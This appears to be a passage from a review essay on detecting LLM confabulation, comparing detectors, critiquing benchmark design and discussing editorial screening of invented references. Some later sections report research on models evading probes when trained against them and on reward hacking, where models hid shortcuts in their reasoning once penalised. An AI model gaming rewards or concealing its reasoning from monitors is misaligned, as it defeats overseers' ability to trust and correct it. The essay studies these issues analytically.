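The tests by Li and colleagues indirectly check this pattern with more models. Each model generated its own answers, and GPT-4o-mini marked them against reference answers. Two of the 17 test sets are useful to compare. TriviaQA contains general-knowledge questions, and a model that lacks the relevant fact may give a different guess each time. TruthfulQA contains questions about popular misconceptions, which a model is more likely to repeat. The table gives the range of AUROCs across five models.

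| Method | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.58–0.83 | 0.59–0.73 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.70–0.79 | 0.54–0.60 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | 0.72–0.92 | 0.63–0.67 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's probe | 0.83–0.92 | 0.75–0.86 |

Both methods that compare repeated answers do much worse on misconceptions, where semantic entropy performs close to chance. The probe's performance drops less. We would expect this if comparing repeated answers misses stable errors and hidden states reveal some of them.

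However, the probe was trained on other TruthfulQA questions with the right labels, so it may partly detect the kind of question the model gets wrong. The team also did not measure how often each wrong answer recurred. TruthfulQA probably produces some unstable errors, and TriviaQA some stable ones.

### Answers that the model did not write

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) argue that much of the reported progress in detection comes from badly built tests. They ran 22 detectors on six test sets using Llama 3.3 70B. They tested eleven other models too, but with only four detectors and two test sets.

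Four of the test sets, including HaluEval, supply ready-made right and wrong answers for the model to read, so a detector can use differences in the text, as with the style shortcut. To measure this, the team built a baseline that compares the words of the answers without running a language model. Its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA.

The researchers also tested their own probe, DRIFT, which measures how hidden states change from layer to layer. It scored 0.96 on the answers supplied with HaluEval but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own.

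The drop is better evidence than the baseline. The baseline's formula gives a single number for the similarity between a wrong answer and the reference answer, and the paper doesn't explain how this becomes a score for each answer. If the software compares every answer with the reference, the baseline depends on already having the correct answer, so its result of 0.98 doesn't show that anyone could spot the fabrications from their wording.

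Supplied answers didn't raise every detector's score either. On HaluEval, 15 of the 22 detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.58, including Azaria and Mitchell's probe at 0.54. If the label is so easy to detect from the text, it is odd that this probe missed it when DRIFT, a fairly similar probe, detected it.

The 0.62 may also be too low. Azaria and Mitchell's probe scored 0.80 when Li and colleagues tested it on HaluEval questions with answers that Llama 3.3 70B wrote itself.

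### Contradictions in the PARALLAX results

Hussain and Kantarcioglu's results table contradicts their statement that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, where a model answers from supplied documents and experts mark unsupported statements. In the table, a method that measures how much hidden states vary across ten answers scored 0.78, and a probe called PRISM scored 0.39. Another of the 22 methods has no RAGTruth score.

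The 0.78 would be the best result on this test set by a wide margin, but it is hard to interpret. An appendix lists the temperature as 0 for all generation, to remove random variation. Ten answers to the same question would then be practically identical, and a method that compares them would have almost no differences to measure. SelfCheckGPT's scores, between 0.43 and 0.56 on all six test sets, are what we would expect in that case. But the hidden-state method's scores are too far from 0.50 for its ten answers to have been identical. Either the appendix is wrong or the settings differed between methods, so the study is weak evidence against using repeated answers to detect fabrication.

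The same hidden-state method scored 0.27 on TruthfulQA. The paper attributes this to the wrong answers being confident myths, which vary less than right answers. But the method trains a classifier on labelled examples, so the classifier should have learned that low variation means an error. A likelier cause is that the team split the data without keeping together the right and wrong answers that TruthfulQA supplies for each question. The same flaw probably pushed a classifier below 50% on the medical pairs from Kwok and colleagues.

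The study's most favourable results for probes come from HaluBench, a collection of questions from several fields. DRIFT and the probe by Azaria and Mitchell both scored 0.91 with Llama 3.3 70B and averaged 0.88 over the twelve models. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe the answers as freely generated, but the models they tested probably didn't write them. The test set has 500 answers, 250 right and 250 wrong, with a single set of labels. If the twelve models had written their own answers, they would have made different mistakes, and each model would have needed its own set of labels.

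If so, the probes were checking other systems' text. That could help someone check a suspect document, but it doesn't show that a model's hidden states reveal its own fabrications. Right and wrong answers may also differ only superficially. The text baseline scored 0.77 on HaluBench in the main results, although a diagram in the same paper shows about 0.50. DRIFT, which uses 49,164 numbers per answer, reached its full score on HaluBench with only about 20 training examples. It scored 0.52 when trained on HaluBench and tested on RAGTruth.

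Li and colleagues got much better results on RAGTruth. The best detector for each of their four main models was a trained probe, and these probes scored from 0.70 to 0.84. PRISM reached 0.80 on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.39 in *PARALLAX*. The two studies used different models, answers and labels, so the scores alone don't show why the results differ.

The higher figures also have problems. Li and colleagues trained and tested each probe on the same dataset, so the figures don't show whether it would fail on new topics. They also changed some methods. For example, they trained the semantic entropy probe to predict errors instead of entropy, so its results don't test the original idea.

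Their per-dataset results contain more than a thousand scores, apparently none below 0.50. Several detectors performed close to guessing, so chance alone should have put some scores below 0.50. The team may have reversed any that were, as Orgad and colleagues did. Reversing them makes a useless detector look slightly useful.

### Faulty marking and long answers

Even when a model writes its own answers, a test depends on marking them correctly. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) examined the common shortcut of marking an answer wrong if its ROUGE-L score against the reference answer is below 0.3. The score combines the share of the answer's words that match the reference, in order, with the share of the reference's words that the answer includes.

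Suppose the reference is "Paris" and a model answers "The capital of France is Paris". One word in six matches, and the answer covers the whole reference, so the score is:

2 × (1/6 × 1) / (1/6 + 1) ≈ 0.29

The marking software would mark this correct answer as a hallucination because it is a full sentence. A detector that merely flags long answers would then be scored as correct for flagging it.

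Three people checked 200 of Mistral 7B's answers. They agreed with ROUGE on only 40% of the answers it marked wrong, compared with 74% for GPT-4o-mini. Each method caught 96% of the wrong answers. The sample was chosen to include many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so ROUGE probably does better on ordinary ones.

The team then tested six detectors on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with both kinds of marking. The score for perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model gave its own words, fell the most. On one set of questions, its score on Mistral fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides by the lower number; dividing by the starting score, as is usual, gives 31%. Semantic entropy changed less, from 0.75 to 0.76 on Llama and from 0.78 to 0.71 on Mistral.

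This problem doesn't affect the main figures from Farquhar and colleagues, who had GPT-4 mark the answers.

Length remained informative with the better marking. Janiak and colleagues showed the models five example answers and then used only the average length of ten answers as a detector:

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of ten answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
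| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |

The paper's claim that length can rival semantic entropy is fair for Mistral, though semantic entropy has the higher average on both models. The two measures are also correlated, so semantic entropy may partly be detecting length.

A model may write a longer answer when it lacks a fact. But the team also counted refusals as hallucinations, and "I don't have enough information to answer that" is much longer than "Paris". Some of the length signal could come from refusals, which readers can recognise without a detector.

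### The disagreement about semantic entropy

Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 in the original tests by Farquhar and colleagues, but only 0.58 to 0.62 across the 17 test sets that Li and colleagues used. Some of this gap comes from the tasks, because Li and colleagues included summaries, computer code and mathematics, where two good answers can be hard to group by meaning.

The gap doesn't disappear on easier ground. Both Janiak and colleagues and Li and colleagues gave TriviaQA questions to Llama 3.1 8B and had GPT-4o-mini mark the answers:

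| Method | Janiak and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Perplexity | 0.79 | 0.91 |

Janiak and colleagues and Li and colleagues ranked the two methods in opposite orders, so a reader of either study alone would think the question more settled than it is. Janiak and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and counted refusals as errors. Li and colleagues sampled five, excluded refusals, and used a different entailment model from earlier work because the usual one didn't run on their system.

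How they weight the answers may matter more. They use the total log-probability of each answer, so a difference of 5 between two answers gives weights of 0.993 and 0.007. Even if the two answers contradict each other, the entropy is only 0.04, whereas equal weights would give 0.69. Long answers can easily differ by more than 5, so this version may indicate near certainty when the answers disagree. That would help explain its scores of 0.51 to 0.62 on mathematics, where a simpler measure based on the same log-probabilities scored 0.65 to 0.83. Counting the answers in each group, as Farquhar and colleagues also did, avoids the problem.

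*PARALLAX* doesn't help settle the dispute, because it never measures the entropy of repeated answers as a detector. It instead tests two probes designed to predict semantic entropy, which score from 0.49 to 0.67. An AUROC of 0.7 to 0.8 is a reasonable expectation for short factual questions, but there is little reason to expect the same on other tasks.

### What each signal costs

Hussain and Kantarcioglu estimate that checking one answer from a 70-billion-parameter model with SelfCheckGPT takes about ten minutes of dedicated computing, because the model has to write ten more answers. Azaria and Mitchell's probe takes about a tenth of a second once the hidden states are available. Most of the effort in using the probe goes into labelling examples. In the same study, it came close to its best TruthfulQA score with 250 labelled examples.

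The table compares the signals by AUROC unless it gives another measure.

| Signal | Access needed | Cost per item | Best evidence | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing style | Text | Very low | At most 56% accuracy on matched medical answers (Kwok and colleagues) | Fabrications in the model's usual style |
| Form of a reference | Text | Very low | 0.88, but mostly with real papers labelled as fabricated (Naser) | Well-formed inventions |
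| Stated confidence | Model | One short reply | 0.58–0.64 over 17 test sets (Li and colleagues) | Confident errors |
| Word probabilities | Probabilities from the model | Very low | 0.65–0.73 over the same sets (Li and colleagues) | Errors that the model finds likely |
| Repeated answers | Model | Usually 5–20 more answers | About 0.7–0.8 on short factual questions (Farquhar and colleagues, Janiak and colleagues) | Stable confabulations |
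| Trained probe | Weights and labelled examples | Low after training | 0.73–0.78 over 17 test sets (Li and colleagues) | New topics and kinds of text |

These figures come from different tests, so small differences between rows mean little. Greater access to a model doesn't guarantee a better detector. On Llama 3.2 3B, Li and colleagues found that methods using word probabilities and methods using internal states both averaged 0.66. Several of the internal-state methods performed poorly, which lowered their average.

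### What a fair test would need

One model should write all the answers without instructions to invent anything, as in a proper test of style. This removes differences in authorship, but not in length. Researchers could compare right and wrong answers of similar length, or report how well length alone separates right answers from wrong ones alongside the results for every detector. They should mark answers by meaning, have people check a random sample, and put refusals in a separate group.

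Researchers should test a detector on topics that weren't in its training data, and keep all versions of a question together in either the training set or the test set. A detector that reads only text should also be tested on output from models it wasn't trained on, while a probe needs retraining for each model. Researchers should decide before the test whether a high score means an answer is right or wrong.

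Researchers should report results separately for stable and unstable confabulations, and compare each group with the same set of correct answers to measure false alarms. To sort the errors, they should repeat and reword each question and check whether the wrong answers agree. They should use a different set of answers for this than the detector uses. If the same ten answers determine both whether an error is stable and its semantic entropy, semantic entropy will fail on stable errors by definition.

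Such a test would have to be large. Kim and colleagues found that persistent errors made up 4% of wrong answers when the models could admit doubt. At that rate, collecting 400 persistent errors would take about 10,000 wrong answers, and some of the 400 would still turn out to be unstable.

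## Will the traces survive more capable models?

Large samples of wrong answers become harder to collect as models improve, and the errors that remain may differ from those researchers have studied. Most experiments on repeated answers and hidden states used freely downloadable models that are now well behind the best. Developers have since improved recall, added web search and extended post-training, and these changes don't affect every trace in the same way.

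### Fewer errors, and perhaps more stable ones

Naser's audit of references that models wrote without web search allows four comparisons, each between models from the same developer. The percentages are the shares of references with no confirmed match.

| Comparison | Older or smaller model | Newer or larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, newer model | GPT-4o-mini: 45.3% | GPT-5-mini: 11.4% |
| Anthropic, newer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku: 48.8% | Claude Haiku 4.5: 56.8% |
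| OpenAI, larger model | GPT-5-nano: 23.3% | GPT-5-mini: 11.4% |
| Meta, larger model | Llama 4 Scout: 49.4% | Llama 4 Maverick: 33.5% |

The larger model did better in both comparisons, but the newer one did better only for OpenAI. The rise in unmatched references from Anthropic's newer model may not mean that it invented more, because many of them were real papers with slightly wrong details. OpenAI's improvement may come partly from supplying fewer references. Given the same prompts, GPT-4o-mini supplied 7,824 and GPT-5-mini only 3,555, and GPT-5-mini may have left out the papers it had learned least well.

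The OpenAI and Anthropic models in the table are small and cheap, so the flagship models of late 2026 probably fabricate less. Detection depends on which errors remain. Naser reviews a study by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depression, but 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. If better recall limits errors to ever more obscure topics, models will still be guessing among many weakly supported answers, and repeating the question will still expose the guesses.

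Less encouragingly, Tan and colleagues found that errors varying between answers became much rarer in larger models, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors, of which 80 are unstable and 20 stable, and a consistency check catches 90% of the unstable ones and none of the stable ones. The check catches 72 of the 100 errors. If the next model makes 20 unstable errors and the same 20 stable ones, the check catches 18 of 40. Its success rate drops from 72% to 45%, even though the number of errors it misses falls from 28 to 22.

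I would therefore expect consistency checks to become less useful, though more slowly for obscure facts than for popular misconceptions.

### Models still write like themselves

Better writing could also erase differences in style. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested six models available in January 2026, including GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They gave the models writing samples from 100 Amazon reviewers and asked for new reviews in each reviewer's style.

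The study compared the imitations with the originals using software that turns a text's style into a list of numbers and measures the distance between two texts. Two reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart on average, and two by different people 0.37. An imitation counted as successful if it was within about 0.26 of the original. Most models had difficulty meeting this threshold, and the measurements largely separated their texts from those of the people they were imitating. Gemini 3 Pro seemed to do best, but it had copied phrases and whole sentences from the samples far more than human authors reuse their own.

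So the authorship fingerprint persists, at least against simple prompts, but it doesn't distinguish a model's false sentences from its true ones. Nobody has yet shown convincingly that confabulation has its own style, so there is no good evidence on whether such a style would fade or persist.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

A model with web search can copy a reference from a page it has opened instead of recalling one. The authors, title and venue then belong to the same work, so the mismatch that exposes many invented references disappears.

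Rao and colleagues measured how well this works for web links. They collected about 23,000 links that ten models with search had given in answer to 100 research questions. They looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. An archived copy showed that the link had once worked, and they counted dead links without a copy as invented. By this measure, the models invented between 3.0% and 13.3% of their links. The paper calls these rates lower bounds, but they could be too high, because a real page that vanished before the archive saved it also counts as invented.

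Two of the ten systems were research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports. Together they invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight simpler systems. The agents' combined rate was high because of Google's agent, which supplied nearly three quarters of their links and invented 13.3% of its own. It gave about 113 links per question, so a typical report would contain about 15 invented ones. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, which is below the average for the simpler systems, so longer research may not be the cause of the higher rate.

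Four of OpenAI's simpler systems had about 110 dead links in total, none with an archived copy. Real pages often go offline, so a system that copies its links from search results should produce at least a few dead links that once worked. These four systems probably composed some of their links without looking them up.

All these systems date from 2025, and this fault is easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models an 83-line link checker and let them correct their answers before finishing. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The checker couldn't classify 10% to 20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visits.

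A working link can still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. For example, a model might cite a real drug trial in adults as evidence about children. Rao and colleagues only tested whether links worked, so their rates don't include such cases. Liu and colleagues found the same fault in court filings.

Most of the traces described so far would not reveal this, because every detail of the reference is correct. Asking again may not help either, because the search could return the same page and the model could misread it in the same way. Probes might detect some of these errors, but the two studies that tested them on answers based on supplied documents reached different conclusions about whether they work.

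The remaining trace is a contradiction between the claim and its source, and finding it requires the source. In the medical experiment by Kwok and colleagues, GPT-4o was a much better detector when it had the correct passage. Mismatched bibliographic details will therefore become rarer where models search and check what they find, but they should persist in references that models write from memory.

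### Rewarding an answer along with its mistakes

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. In reinforcement learning, a late stage of post-training, the model tries a question several times, and training makes the attempts that earn a high reward more likely. The reward often depends only on the final answer, so if the answer is right, training also reinforces any false statement in the reasoning that led to it.

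*LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) tested whether models learn these false statements. In the paper's illustration, a model asked about the world's highest mountain suggests that Everest is in Arizona and 3,000 metres tall, takes this back, and then correctly answers "Mount Everest". The reward applies to the whole text, including the false claims.

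They trained six open models on 3,609 questions from either TriviaQA or a collection about stories and articles. From each question's correct attempts they took one false statement and turned it into a multiple-choice question, with the false statement as one of four options. They saved copies of the model during training and calculated a memorisation score for each statement:

m = (average recall in the later copies) − (recall in the last copy before the model made the statement)

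Recall is 1 if the model picks the false statement and 0 if it doesn't. It rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points, so the models picked about one more of every 20 false statements than before. For false statements from questions outside the training set, the average rise was 0.17 points.

Retracting a statement made almost no difference. The scores for retracted and unretracted statements were within 0.18 points of each other in every model. The effect was strongest on the hardest questions. The models also became less likely to abstain on questions about the false statements, by 7.23% on average.

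This can turn an unstable confabulation into a stable one. A guess that the model happened to make once becomes the answer it tends to give, and the model is less likely to express doubt. Such guesses are common, since between 27% and 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false statement.

The effect is small, though, and these are small models. Picking a false statement from four options is also easier than producing it unprompted, so Atmakuru and Goyal measured how likely the model was to write each statement in response to the original question. This probability rose sharply for the reinforced statements, with no comparable rise for the others. That is some evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning makes all of a model's wrong guesses more stable.

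A different reward could have the opposite effect. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini already declines to answer far more often than o4-mini did. If models learn to decline when their guesses vary, fewer unstable confabulations will reach the user, and stable ones will make up a larger share of those that remain.

Post-training could also disturb the internal signals. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites an experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues with probes meant to detect deception. After reinforcement learning that never targeted the probes, the probes' average AUROC on unfamiliar material across four models was 0.376, which is worse than guessing. This could suggest that the models had learned to hide what they represent as true.

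The paper offers a simpler explanation. Researchers often train such probes on prompts that call for the true answer, so the labels are the same whether they mark true answers or the answers the prompt calls for. If a later prompt calls for a false answer, a probe that tracks what the prompt calls for will rank false answers above true ones. An AUROC of 0.376 for truth would then correspond to 0.624 for the answer the prompt calls for.

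The result is also very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.261. If that describes the spread between the four models, the average of 0.376 is within about one standard error of the score expected from guessing. Probes for confabulation may not fail in this way, because a prompt that leads to a confabulation doesn't usually call for a false answer.

### Training against a detector

A developer with a good detector will want to use it in training by penalising whatever it flags. The model could then learn to fabricate less, or to fabricate in ways the detector misses.

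Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, tried this with probes on Google's Gemma 3 12B:

1. The model writes a long factual answer.
2. One probe locates the factual claims, and another estimates whether each is unsupported.
3. The model gets each suspicious claim back and chooses whether to keep, retract or correct it.
4. Two further probes score the retractions and corrections, and training rewards high scores.

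The complete system, which also picked the best of 32 attempts at each correction, reduced unsupported claims by 58%. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the model inventing less in the first place. Another 35 came from inserting corrections as the model wrote, which seems to have made the rest of the text more careful, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The trained model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it hadn't simply become vaguer.

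In the one run the team checked, the probes that supplied the reward still worked after training, selecting equally good corrections whether they were applied to the trained model's hidden states or the original's. In the trained model's text, 85% to 88% of the claims that the monitoring probe flagged were unsupported, and it flagged 56% to 61% of all unsupported claims. Without the same measurement on the original model, we can't tell whether the monitoring probe got worse.

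This is the best evidence that a signal can survive such training, but the design made evasion difficult. The reward probes read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text. The trained model could therefore raise its score only by writing something different, not by rearranging its own hidden states. The monitoring probe wasn't part of the reward. Prasad and colleagues accept that longer training might still teach a model to evade the probes. They also used Gemini 2.5 Pro both to label the training data and to measure the improvement, so any systematic mistake in its judgement would look like improvement.

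The type of probe may also matter. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites work by Gupta and Jenner in which a model was under pressure to evade probes. Probes that score each token separately became highly vulnerable, while those that use the highest score in a passage, or weigh its tokens against one another, remained robust. Obeso and colleagues' probe for long texts uses the highest score, and the probes in *Features as Rewards* weigh tokens against one another.

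Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example of what can go wrong, though it concerns shortcuts rather than confabulation. A model takes a shortcut when it earns the reward without doing the task properly, such as by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The report analyses a small training run in which the penalty for shortcuts also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant.

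If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 at the start would have become 126 by the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46 and openly discussed ones would have fallen from 89 to 80, so the wording would have changed far more than the behaviour.

By analogy, penalising every answer in which a detector finds signs of doubt could teach a model to write "It was 2019" instead of "I think it was 2019". The analogy is imperfect, because a model that takes a shortcut has something definite to leave out, while a model that confabulates lacks the fact and could only stop expressing its uncertainty. Doubt expressed in words therefore seems the easiest signal to lose through careless training. Hidden states seem safer, as long as the reward doesn't depend on them directly.

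Training can also strengthen a signal. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a post-training method that makes written reasoning more informative without using any monitor's verdicts, so the model can't learn from them what to evade. After this training, monitors that read the reasoning and probes that read hidden states both predicted safety-related behaviour better on three benchmarks. Nobody seems to have tried the method on confabulation, but it gives some reason to think that developers can keep the signals from fading.

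### Larger models and unwritten reasoning

If internal signals faded as models grew, the probes built so far would be of little use for the largest ones. There is little evidence on whether this happens. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested twelve models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, but on HaluBench the better probes did only slightly better with Llama 3.3 70B than they did on average, and the models probably didn't write the HaluBench answers themselves.

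Larger models were better at checking other models' text in the tests by Obeso and colleagues. They may not be better at detecting their own errors, since those will mostly concern facts they haven't learned. The evidence therefore doesn't show that detection gets worse with model size alone, or that it clearly improves. Results from the classifier that reads only the text of a reference don't show how size affects text-based traces either, because they varied widely across unseen models for reasons that seem unrelated to size.

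A model may write in its reasoning that it can't remember who wrote a paper, and then confidently list authors in its answer. Anyone who can read the reasoning can spot that fabrication immediately.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, suggests that such reasoning will become less informative. It measures how well a model can solve problems without writing steps and how well it can control the steps it does write. Both abilities make reasoning harder to monitor. Base models that predict text better can do more without written steps, and some changes in architecture increase this ability further. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control over the written reasoning.

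draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link between better prediction and unwritten reasoning. One architectural change mentioned there is the looped transformer, which passes a text through the same layers several times, so that more of the work happens before the model writes anything.

The evidence on control is more mixed. In earlier tests on two families of open models, OpenAI found that control increased somewhat with size but decreased quickly with more post-training and longer reasoning. The later finding that reinforcement learning can increase control doesn't necessarily contradict this, because the effect may depend on what the training rewards.

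Losing the written reasoning might matter less for detecting confabulation than for detecting sabotage or cheating. Recalling an author's name takes few steps, so a model may never have written much about it. Atmakuru and Goyal found that written reasoning also contains many false statements that the model later takes back, so a monitor that flagged all of them would raise many false alarms. Still, an explicit admission of ignorance is one of the clearest traces an examiner could find, and the evidence suggests that this trace is fading. Hidden states would remain available, but only to people with access to the weights.

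### Detection without labelled errors

Better technology can't remove every limit on detection. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) proves that a detector that learns only from true statements will fail in most settings, however much computing power it has.

Their setting has a list of possible worlds, each defined by the set of statements that are true in it. One of them, K, is the real world, but the detector isn't told which. It receives the true statements of K one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, and every true statement eventually appears. It can also check whether the model would produce any given statement. The model hallucinates if G, the set of everything it can produce, contains anything outside K. After each statement, the detector classifies the model as hallucinating or not, and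 it succeeds if its classifications are all correct from some point on.

According to the theorem, detecting fabrication is possible exactly when a learner could work out from the same true statements which world is real. This is an old problem in learning theory, and it has no solution for most collections of worlds.

The paper uses worlds made of numbers to illustrate the difficulty. The first world contains all multiples of 1, the second all multiples of 2, and so on. The example doesn't work because the smallest number in each world identifies that world, so a detector only has to wait until that number appears.

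An example that does work has a world for each n that contains only the numbers from 1 to n, plus one world that contains every number. The model can produce every number, so it hallucinates in all the limited worlds but not in the unlimited one. Suppose the detector sees the number 1 again and again. The real world could be the one that contains only 1, so the detector must eventually guess that the model hallucinates. It then sees 2 repeatedly until it makes the same guess, then 3, and so on. Every number eventually appears, so the real world is the unlimited one and the model doesn't hallucinate, yet the detector has guessed wrongly infinitely many times. However many true statements the detector has seen, it can't tell whether an unseen statement is false or has just not come up yet.

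Karbasi and colleagues proved that detection is possible for every collection of worlds if the detector eventually receives every possible statement marked true or false. The detector can check each statement marked false until it finds one that the model would produce. But it may not find one until somebody has labelled the very statement that the model gets wrong, which is closer to looking a claim up than to recognising a fabrication.

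The theorem doesn't rule out semantic entropy, which works fairly well on short factual questions without using labelled errors. The theorem concerns whether a detector can eventually establish with certainty that a model never produces a false statement, while semantic entropy only has to rank answers better than chance. The detector in the theorem is also given only the statements the model can produce, not how often it produces them or what happens inside it.

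In practice, the best probes depend on labelled errors, which take more work to collect from better models. Finding 400 errors to train on means checking about 800 answers if the model is wrong half the time, but about 20,000 if it is wrong 2% of the time. The better model's errors will also tend to be ones that only a specialist can recognise. A developer could reuse labels from an older model, but a probe trained on those may miss the kinds of error that only the newer model makes.

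## Using the signals in editing, courts and model oversight

When almost every item a detector examines is genuine, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false flags than true ones. Zhao and colleagues estimate that about 0.39% of arXiv references in August 2025 were invented, based on the rise in untraceable references since ChatGPT appeared.

Suppose an editor screens 10,000 such references with a detector that catches 80% of the invented ones and wrongly flags 10% of the real ones. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the detector's AUROC is about 0.93, higher than Naser's classifier achieved from the text of references.

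| | Invented | Real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 31 | 996 | 1,027 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 8,965 | 8,973 |
| Total | 39 | 9,961 | 10,000 |

Only 3% of the flags are right, so an editor who treated each flag as proof of fabrication would almost always be wrong. The average arXiv paper has about 30 references. If false alarms are independent, about 96% of papers with 30 genuine references would get at least one flag.

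The detector is still useful for choosing which references to check. Looking up the 1,027 flagged references finds 31 of the 39 invented ones, while looking up 1,027 at random would find about four.

The same flag is stronger evidence where invention is more common:

| Where the references come from | Share invented | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv, August 2025 | 0.39% | 3% |
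| SSRN, August 2025 | 1.91% | 13% |
| Manuscripts that arXiv rejected, August 2025 | 2.2% | 15% |
| A chatbot's unchecked list (assumed) | 20% | 67% |

For half of its flags on arXiv to be right, the detector could wrongly flag at most about one in 320 real references. For 95% to be right, it could wrongly flag at most about one in 6,000. No signal described so far that works without looking up the claim has shown a false-alarm rate that low.

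### From submission to print

Moderation on arXiv removes some invented references, although it isn't designed to audit reference lists. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that moderators had rejected and found far more invented references in them than in accepted ones, probably because careless papers tend to have other faults too. Even so, they estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent citations pass moderation.

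Journals catch few of the rest. The team traced 2,241 preprints with unmatched references from bioRxiv, the biology archive, to their published versions in PubMed Central, and 85.3% of the invented references in the preprints were still there after peer review and editing. This percentage and the earlier one come from different archives, so multiplying them wouldn't give the share that survives both stages.

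A journal's reputation is little help in deciding where to look for invented material. Rates of invention were clearly lower in the most influential tenth of the biomedical journals and higher in the least influential tenth, but in the rest they varied from 0.11% to 0.24% without a clear trend.

Editors could look up every reference, which makes more sense than relying on a signature, but people would then have to sort out the many failed searches. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, which generated almost 9,000 support tickets. If each submission had 30 references, that would be about 1.2 million references in a month. The software used by Zhao and colleagues had failed to match 1.54% of references before its final search of Google Scholar. At that rate, arXiv would have about 19,000 references to check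 by hand, which would take nearly 1,600 hours at five minutes each.

### How a lookup goes wrong

A search can fail because the database lacks the work. Zhao and colleagues expect this to happen most with niche venues and heavily mathematical papers. In some fields, references customarily omit the title, so a title search cannot work. Authors also misspell names and copy the wrong year, as they did before chatbots existed.

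The software can also misread the reference. The checker that Neralla and colleagues tested uses a language model to split each reference into title, authors, venue and year. The model doesn't always split the same reference the same way, so checking it again can produce a different search and a different verdict.

The database may also return nothing because it limits how many requests it accepts. The checker then gives the reference a score of zero and labels it "likely hallucinated", so a real paper could get that label. A test made up only of invented references, such as the NeurIPS set, counts the label as correct even when a failed lookup caused it.

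On that set, the checker labelled 66 references likely hallucinated, 28 partially supported and 6 verified. Neralla and colleagues report a detection rate of 94%, which counts the partially supported ones as caught. An editor who acted only on the "likely hallucinated" label would catch 66%. Real references with minor mistakes will probably often be labelled partially supported too, so a person needs to check that group.

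When an editor can't find a cited source, it is sensible to repeat the search, try a second database, and then ask the author for a copy. Someone who has read the paper can usually supply it quickly. An author who can't may have copied the reference from another bibliography, so the failure shows that nobody checked the reference, but not necessarily that a chatbot wrote it.

### When the checker reads the wrong source

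A cited paper can be real and still not support the claim. The librarian Aaron Tay observes that the errors now left in AI research tools are mostly of this kind, along with small mistakes in bibliographic details that the tools inherit from their indexes. To check whether a paper supports a claim, someone has to find the right passage and compare the two.

Kwok and colleagues tested how well checkers perform when given the wrong passage. They used macro F1, which averages performance on true and false answers. GPT-4o scored 91 out of 100 with the correct passage and about 60 with none. The paper also reports a fall to about 35 with a deliberately wrong passage, but it is unclear which model scored 35. The abstract attributes the fall to a "strong LLM", while a figure caption says that only the small model Qwen3-4B dropped below chance.

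Kwok and colleagues conclude that the checker relies on the passage and is misled by it. Its score of 35 is close to the 33 that a checker would get on a balanced test by giving every answer the same label. More specifically, then, it may have rejected nearly everything because the passage didn't support it, or accepted nearly everything because the passage didn't contradict it. An editor would notice a checker that rejected everything, but might think one that accepted everything was working well.

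They then tried having the checker abstain when the passage looked irrelevant, which they judged by how many distinctive words it shared with the question. When half the passages were right and half were wrong, abstaining raised the score from 61.0 to 74.2, and 99% of the cases the checker still answered had the right passage.

The improvement applies only to those cases. Since right passages made up half of the mixture, the checker must have left at least about half of all cases to a person. The wrong passages were also easy to recognise, with an average similarity to the question of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the right ones. The wrong passages that a search engine returns are usually more similar to the question than that. For example, a trial of the same drug in a different group of patients would share most of the question's words and would probably pass the relevance test.

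Sending a doubtful claim to an expert is also of little use unless the expert can read the whole source. Three annotators with biomedical training, who saw both answers and the retrieved snippet, scored only 53.3 by majority vote.

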